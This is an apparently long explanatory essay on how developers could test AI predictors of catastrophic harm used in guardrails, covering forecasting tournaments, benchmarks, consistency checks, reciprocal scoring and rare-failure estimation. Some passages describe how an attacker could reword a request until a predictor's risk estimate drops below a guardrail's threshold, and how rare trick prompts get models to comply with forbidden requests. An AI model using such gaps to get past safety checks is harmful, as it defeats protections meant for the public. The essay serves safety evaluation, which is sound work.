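The four AI questions are an exception because the groups disagreed about them. Multiplying the ratios of their probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the four outcomes were independent, and nearer 3 to 1 if they amounted to a single surprise. The results are decent evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would improve, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a more capable AI would kill everyone.

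More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Since both groups thought a yes unlikely, this question too will probably provide little evidence about which group is more accurate.

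Suppose one XPT participant puts the probability of a harm at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand. The tournament's results give no reason to prefer the estimate from the participant who forecast hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks more accurately.

### Do such numbers deserve any weight?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but extinction caused by AI has no comparable past. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In the XPT, the estimates of an AI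 expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed at least a hundredfold. A government that restricts the release of AI models owes a justification to the people who lose by it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a respected forecaster's guess provides one.

They also deny that a good track record can justify the guess. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F reports the true probability, and so does G, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the same number under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

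That claim is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, and chance differences between the two sets of events far outweigh the difference between F and G. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score. Detecting a gross overestimate takes even fewer. Suppose a predictor gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three, zero events in 300 is enough to reject an average probability of 1%. Distinguishing one in a million from one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such events, more than any human tournament could supply.

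They are still right that it matters how similar the questions are. A good record on elections doesn't make a forecaster credible when they predict that aliens will land next year, and a predictor that was right about 300 assorted rare events might still be wrong about outbreaks.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards, because its penalty for a low estimate has no limit if the event happens. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% gets the best expected score by saying about 0.5%, close to the top of the range. But 0.5% is also the correct probability given that person's beliefs, so the score does not bias the estimate. The example does show how confident forecasters must be in their reasoning to justify a tiny estimate. If a forecaster's reasoning leads to one in a million, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the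 reasoning is wrong and the risk is really 1%, the overall estimate should be about 11 in a million.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus writing in a personal capacity, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret in very different ways. Numbers also let others see how a forecaster's view changes. In December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. Its estimate reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident denials, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but there have been many wars, and the community had fresh news every day.

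In another of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both consider a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. Both would treat the attack as evidence of greater risk, though they disagree about how likely it is and how much it would change their estimates.

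The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it strengthens the case for writing such numbers down, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

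Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. A company with a guardrail is a private decision maker, but their doubts about forecasting skill still apply to its predictor.

### AI forecasters draw level

AI predictors can answer far more questions than people can, so their track records grow faster. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

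Superforecasters still led in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), nor did that of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

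Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common. The institute had warned that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time.

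Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system did no better than the market, and its written explanations cited market trackers.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much entrants' forecasts improved on the prices they were shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price itself. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, which beat the price by 0.022 in Brier score per question, and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be judged without the correction, because other people had singled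 them out before the analysis. Judged that way, both did significantly better than the price. The human forecasters had also seen the prices. When the benchmark's own baseline models did not see the price, they scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50.

A live contest on shared questions avoids most of these problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes one between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals had won by 20 points per question in spring 2025, but in summer 2026 they led by 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Hatch would object that these professionals are not superforecasters, but the contest makes it easier to believe that AI systems match human forecasters on ordinary questions.

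A guardrail, though, depends on conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The people he interviewed thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best humans. The institute is now testing cause and effect in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the outcomes, which they can't do in the real world. Forecasts of AI progress are another weakness. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, after top forecasters had put the chance at 5% in the middle of that year.

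Parity on ForecastBench is almost no evidence that an estimate of one in a million is accurate. The benchmark does include unlikely events, since according to Dominus about half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But its scores derive from the Brier score. If an event doesn't happen, a predictor that gave it 1% and one that gave it one in a million get scores that differ by 0.0001. Cassi's average advantage over the market price is 220 times as large. A system could therefore lead the table even if its small probabilities were wrong by a factor of 10,000.

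### Leaked answers and lucky bets

Live tests are slow, so developers often give a model information up to some past date and ask it about events that have since happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways this can go wrong.

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a test question from the fact that the outcome is already known. In 2021, someone could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model given this question in a 2025 test can work out that the answer is no, because the testers could only know the outcome by then if she had died. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that allowed this kind of deduction, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

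Search engines can also leak later information. Pages change while keeping their original dates, and today's ranking methods reflect what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic returned the city's virology institute near the top. Developers' stated cutoff dates for training data are also unreliable. GPT-4o responded that it had no information about a presidential meeting in November 2023, after its official cutoff, until Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was a month later. It then gave the correct date, though they acknowledge that this may have been a guess.

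For rare harms, leaked outcomes favour low estimates. News up to 2026 shows that no human-caused outbreak killed 100,000 people in 2024. A predictor with access to that news can estimate the probability of such an outbreak in 2024 at one in a million and get an excellent score. Nobody could tell this forecast from one based on real insight into the risk, because that forecast would usually be tested against a year without such an outbreak too.

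Contests can also reward gambling. Many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both results, but one who assumed a winner had about an even chance of an outstanding score. Developers who test many systems and keep the best may therefore be picking one that gambles. On questions about catastrophes, the equivalent gamble is to assume that nothing will happen, which nearly always scores well.

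Paleka and colleagues also show how the Brier score, where lower is better, undervalues skill on unlikely events. They take 50 questions with a 50% chance of a yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions scores about 0.1. For events with a one-in-a-million chance, perfect foresight would improve the score by only about a millionth of a point per question.

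### Better models with worse tails

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a class of problems on which more capable language models make worse forecasts. General capability is therefore not always a safe guide where scores are uninformative. They asked up to 30 models to give a range of values for each outcome, from a low value to one that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. They scored the answers with a measure that in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so a forecast that is too high by millions is penalized more than one that is too high by hundreds.

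One experiment used 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health intervention reversed them. The models received only the numbers from the growth phase, without labels. Models that scored higher on standard tests made worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62). When the growth was linear and ended in the same kind of sudden drop, more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61). Stronger models evidently recognised the exponential curve and extended it further, which enormously raised the high values in their forecasts but left the low ones unchanged.

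The pattern also appeared in 1,339 seasons of pre-vaccine American measles data, which the researchers had not selected for dramatic reversals. Capability helped with forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but hurt at twenty weeks (−0.41). The effect did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

Telling the models what the numbers measured removed the problem for COVID-19 but didn't help with hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, one model wrote that a currency reform could stop the rise but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

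Scores based on a single threshold did not reveal this. On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, the more capable models did better. Merrill and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the whole range of outcomes, or at least several high thresholds. The most capable model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

These errors were overestimates, and overestimating the starting risk can make the guardrail less cautious, as a broad predicate can. Suppose an answer would raise the true risk from one in a million to ten in a million, a rise of 2.3 in log-odds. If the predictor wrongly adds 100 in a million to both figures by extrapolating a current trend, its estimates become 101 and 110 in a million, a rise of only 0.09. The guardrail would then release the answer. The study can't show how often this would happen, because the highest value it covered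 had a 10% chance of being exceeded, which is 100,000 times the initial risk in this example.

### Testing AI panels where the answers are known

Some quantities in a risk model can't be checked against outcomes, such as the chance that an attacker of a given skill breaks into a given kind of hospital network. Analysts usually estimate them with the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's views, and revise. A Delphi study takes months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with language models assigned different specialist roles, and tests this panel on similar quantities with known answers before using it on the ones that can't be checked.

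For the known answers they used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five to estimate it from the others. These are the results for panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error | Error from guessing the average of the other results |
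|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

They also required the estimates to respond to evidence. When they withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Most of the improvement came from learning which agents were involved, so the panels were largely placing familiar systems on a familiar scale. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the ones they had seen, which is closer to the task of estimating an unprecedented harm.

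The panels were also overconfident. The range that panel members considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. The AI panels' estimates agreed with the human experts' on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, one persistent gap came from an ambiguous question. The researchers found this by reading the panel's reasons, then reworded the question and ran it again. Rerunning it with people would have been slow and expensive.

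An average error of five percentage points is impressive for success rates that range from 0 to 100%, but it is 50,000 times as large as a probability of one in a million. A panel could therefore pass this test without being able to tell one in a million from one in a thousand. A developer who wanted to use such a panel for small probabilities would have to test it on small probabilities and measure the error as a ratio.

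Developers can measure very low success rates on hacking tasks, up to a point, because an AI agent can attempt the same task repeatedly. Measuring a success rate to within about 20% takes around 100 successes. At ten cents an attempt, that would cost $100,000 for a task that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and $10 million for one that succeeds once in a million. A developer could afford to test dozens of tasks of the first kind and perhaps one or two of the second.

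## What can be tested when no outcome will arrive?

Developers can test a harm predictor without waiting for an outbreak. They can check whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, whether they agree with those of other good forecasters, and whether they stay the same when a question is asked differently. They can also try the predictor in an artificial world where they know the true probability of harm. A predictor that does badly on these tests is probably flawed, but one that passes them all may still underestimate the risk of an outbreak.

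### Probabilities that have to fit together

The laws of probability limit what a predictor can coherently claim about related events. An outbreak that kills at least a million people also kills at least 100,000, so reaching the higher toll can't be more probable than reaching the lower one. An outbreak in 2028 is also an outbreak before 2031, so the longer period can't have the lower probability. The overall probability of an outbreak must also equal the average of its probabilities with and without some condition, weighted by how likely the condition is.

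If a predictor breaks one of these rules, developers know that at least one of its answers is wrong without waiting for an outcome. The size of the inconsistency also tells them the minimum size of the error. Suppose a predictor gives an outbreak a 0.3% chance and, when someone rewords the question, a 1.2% chance. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of those answers is off by a factor of two or more. In general, if two answers to the same question differ by a factor of k, at least one is off by a factor of at least √k.

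Checks of this kind can also show what a set of forecasts implies. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists the XPT's median probabilities that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

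Both rows rise with time, as cumulative probabilities must. The experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050 and only 0.05% a year after that, while the superforecasters' figures imply about 0.06% and 0.05%. The experts' sevenfold drop in 2050 is consistent with the rules of probability. They may have expected defences to improve, or they may not have checked their answers for different dates against each other. The medians may also come from different people at each date. An organiser who noticed the drop could have asked the experts to explain it.

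### Language models that contradict themselves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations:

| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
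| Paraphrase | Rewording the question changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. That was the only check involving conditional probabilities, which a guardrail needs. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation failures fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%. Fixing one kind of contradiction therefore did not make the model more consistent overall.

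Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten rules and measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making from it. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the measure is

V = −2 × ln( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) )

The negation check compares a model's probability that an event will happen, p, with its probability that the event won't happen, q. The violation score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting platforms.

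Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The best predictor of accuracy was the conditional check, which tests whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For violations of the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and they tested only a limited set of models. But error rates on a general knowledge exam predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check seems to measure something more specific than general ability.

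Their measure, V, is too lenient for rare harms. Suppose a predictor gives an outbreak a 0.3% chance and gives "no outbreak" 98.5%, which implies a 1.5% chance of one. V is about 0.005, so the predictor passes even though its two estimates differ by a factor of five. If the two answers imply chances of one in a million and one in a thousand, V is only 0.0009. Developers of a guardrail would have to compare the answers as ratios, because the guardrail uses them that way.

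Newer systems still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model built solely to return probabilities. They gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked the same thing in several ways. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the gap was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

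Li and colleagues also cite evidence that Jev answers in whole percentage points and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. Its lowest answer is therefore 1%, more than three times the biosecurity panel's estimate for a large outbreak. A guardrail built on Jev could not represent the panel's estimate or a small change in it.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. When a language model with no special training revised the forecasts, every measured contradiction disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse. They then trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on each group of questions before revising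 the forecasts. This cut the contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, which suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a sign that the reasoning needs rechecking. But averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so much of the benefit may come from running the forecaster more than once.

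### Coherent and wrong

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several projects that have made language models more coherent through training. A developer who did this would need other evidence of accuracy, because an uninformative predictor can be perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes their tests of negation, paraphrase and averaging over a condition. In the tests with three labels, a model could pass every check by giving each label a probability of one third, without reading the text.

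More realistic predictors can also be coherent and far apart:

| Event | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 deaths in a given year | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| At least a million deaths in a given year | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| At least 100,000 deaths in some year out of ten | 3% | 0.03% |
| No outbreak with 100,000 deaths in a given year | 99.7% | 99.997% |

At least one of these predictors is wrong by a factor of ten or more, and checking either one alone can't show which.

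An error that affects every estimate equally may have little effect on a guardrail, because a predictor whose estimates are a hundred times too low both with and without an answer still gets the ratio right. It is worse if the predictor misses a causal link. Suppose that releasing a set of instructions would raise the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 3%, but the predictor gives 0.3% in both cases. Its estimates are coherent, but they imply that the instructions and the outbreak are unrelated, so the guardrail releases the instructions.

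Contradictions are still worth finding, because if a predictor's estimate depends on wording, an attacker can reword a request until the estimate falls below the threshold. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on positions and their rotated or mirrored equivalents. It usually gave similar evaluations, but in rare cases its estimate of the chance of winning changed by up to 69%. Random testing may miss the worst cases, since a deliberate search for large discrepancies found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did.

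### Scoring forecasters against one another

When no outcome will settle a question, organisers can compare forecasters with one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong track records into two groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The scores are ready as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

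Rewarding people for agreeing with each other can give them a reason to report what they believe. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer, then only 500 million can win.

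It is a strong assumption that careful people will reach the same answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters argued about extinction for four months and hardly changed their views. People who know that careful forecasters disagree have to guess which view is more common in the other group, which may not be the view they find convincing.

Private knowledge is another difficulty. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language does best to ignore it if nobody in the other group has seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups help with obscure articles, but secret intelligence about a planned attack would stay unknown however large the group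 was.

Experiments on reciprocal scoring have had encouraging results. In one study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to an ordinary proper scoring rule, or to a control group that wasn't held accountable under either method. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues say the ranking holds up in hindsight. The first study is better evidence, but it had to use questions with known answers, so it can't show that reciprocal scoring works for catastrophes.

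The COVID-19 study also faced a problem that matters for guardrails. A forecaster who is asked how many people will die if the government requires masks may reason that governments require masks when an epidemic is bad. The forecaster would then predict more deaths with a mask requirement than without one, even if they think masks save lives. Karger and colleagues avoided this by asking people to suppose that the policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed.

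Biosecurity experts who review refused queries would need the same instruction. Otherwise they might assume that an AI system would have answered a query only if it was safe. Two groups of experts could then predict each other's median estimates for a sample of refused queries, and the developer could compare the predictor with both groups within days. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend pairing long-range questions with reciprocal questions of this kind. They also advise treating agreement as an imperfect substitute for accuracy and trusting it only where it has reduced noise or bias, or has predicted real outcomes.

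### The best guessers in the XPT

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants who best predicted other participants' estimates gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source than the rest. If people who understand others' views also have better judgement, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

But the same pattern can appear without any skill. Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. The median is 1%. Measured in percentage points, the three best guesses of the median come from the people who said 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Their estimates average about 0.5%, while the other two average 17.5%. This happens because a low estimate can be at most one point below the median, while a high one can be far above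 it. A score based on ratios would treat the two directions more evenly.

The pattern held for every source of risk, but this also adds little evidence. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, so the results for different risks may largely reflect a single difference in outlook.

Agreement is least useful when everyone shares an error. Suppose both groups believe that only a state laboratory could make a certain virus, so they put the annual risk at 0.03% when it is really 0.3%. They would predict one another's estimates perfectly, and a newcomer who knows that the virus has become easier to make would lose money by saying so. AI predictors are especially prone to this problem. If a predictor learned about biological weapons from the same experts' publications, its agreement with them may only reflect that training.

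### Odds or percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction. A reader of its announcement pointed out that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates by a factor of about a million. By the square-root rule, typical answers in at least one of the two formats were wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The reader answered that a smaller effect could still be very large. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, the published figures would mean something very different.

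Nobody in the discussion knew the cause. People who see a percentage sign may think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. Another commenter suspected that examples of very unlikely events would influence people more than the format, and proposed a survey to separate the two effects. One group would see percentages with very unlikely examples, such as a newborn becoming president of the United States, and another would see odds with more likely ones, such as rolling a five.

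Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that estimates of tiny probabilities are so unstable because people usually treat these probabilities as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about such events and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds. It was also testing new ways to ask for estimates, and suggested asking people whether a risk was higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

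Stan Pinsent, a commenter on Morris's post, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the XPT defined extinction as a fall to 5,000 people, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. Many participants may have pictured a loss of 99% or 99.99%, which is probably much more likely. Asking about several levels of loss would show whether they distinguished between them.

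The instability is not a good reason to make forecasters use words or broad categories. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that doing so makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate and discards information, especially from the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But those events have happened often enough for researchers to score forecasts of them, so the finding may not extend to probabilities of one in a million.

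This kind of test takes almost no effort with an AI predictor. A developer can ask for the same estimate as a percentage, as odds and as an expected number of events per million years, and the spread between the answers gives a minimum for the error. A narrow spread is harder to interpret, because a model trained on text about the biosecurity panel might return 0.3% in every format by repeating the panel's number, much as a model with access to the outcomes can appear to predict past events.

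### A slot machine that explodes

In a simulation, developers can compare an estimate with the true probability. Bengio and colleagues did this with the game they used to try out their cautious rules. A player pulls one of ten slot-machine levers at a time, for at most 25 pulls. Each lever has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and its average payoff is the number of places where both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a one. The payoff on each pull varies randomly around this average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the payoff of a pull exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the best-paying levers are the most dangerous.

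There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, few enough for a guardrail to track every theory and update them all after each pull. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each version of the guardrail. One "cheating" version used the true probability of an explosion, which showed how well any guardrail could do with a given refusal threshold.

The cheating guardrail, which used perfect estimates, allowed almost no explosions when the threshold was low. It still allowed many when the threshold was 10%, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The guardrail that averaged over theories was safe at low thresholds but failed often at higher ones. The rule that selects the theory with the largest product of weight and harm was so cautious that it refused nearly everything.

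Results for the rule that keeps every theory with at least a chosen share of the weight depended heavily on that share. With a small share, the rule blocked almost every lever. With a large one, it blocked few and the machine often exploded. The rule's mathematical guarantee is little help in choosing the share. The
probability that the bound is high enough is at least 1 − (share ÷ starting weight of the true theory), and that starting weight is 1/1,024 here. A 95% guarantee therefore requires a share of about 0.005% or less, and the formula guarantees nothing for any share above 0.1%.

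In a separate run without refusals, Bengio and colleagues checked how often this rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With large shares, this happened much more often than the formula guaranteed. But the good overall record came from the less dangerous levers, and for levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low. Anyone who tests a harm predictor on known answers should therefore report the results separately for each level of true risk, because a good average can hide failures on the requests that a guardrail has to refuse.

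A failure in this game is more informative than a success because the game is an easy test. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, the computer could weigh them all exactly, and the risks were tens of percent rather than one in a million. A rule that underestimates danger under those conditions is unlikely to do better when the true explanation may be missing.

### Estimating a model's rarest outputs

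Researchers have also tried to estimate how often language models fail. This is easier than estimating how often outbreaks happen, because a developer can generate millions of outputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two approaches from earlier work: sampling dangerous inputs more often, and extrapolating from near misses.

The first approach is called importance sampling. Suppose one user prompt in 100,000 tries to trick a model with a certain technique, and 1% of those attempts succeed. The overall rate is one in ten million, so a tester who used ordinary prompts would wait a long time for a single failure. A tester who wrote 10,000 prompts with that technique would see about 100 failures, and could multiply the 1% success rate by the technique's share of real traffic. In general, the estimate is

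failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ (how common prompt i is in real use / how often the tester samples it) × (1 if it fails, otherwise 0)

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling finds only the kinds of failure that the tester samples. Schwarzer and Niekum add that it causes failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

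Jones and colleagues used the second approach in 2025. They gave each test prompt a score for how close the model came to failing, such as −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability of a harmful response. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach a given score often falls along a nearly straight line. A developer can extend that line to prompts too rare to appear in the test. For example:

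| Share of prompts that reach the score | Score | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | −3 | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (extrapolated) | −1 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 (extrapolated) | 0 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful response, but the forecast based on it is that about one prompt in 100,000 will have at least a 37% chance of causing one.

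The fitted line is reliable only if the pattern continues. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an offensive first word as a failure. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

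A forecast of how often a model will comply with forbidden requests will be too low if the test set lacks some rare kind of prompt that gets the model to comply. If one prompt in 100 million does so, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can correct the forecast.

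Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to forecast the worst cases in the deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they kept only the adjustments that lowered risk scores.

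One experiment used a language model that had been told never to reveal a password. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that simply minimised the risk. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, the reduction was 14-fold, about the same as from ordinary training for higher rewards. The typical unsquared error therefore fell by factors of roughly eight and four. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3, which leaves a little over half the original unsquared error. In the main experiments, the training also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against it did, or more.

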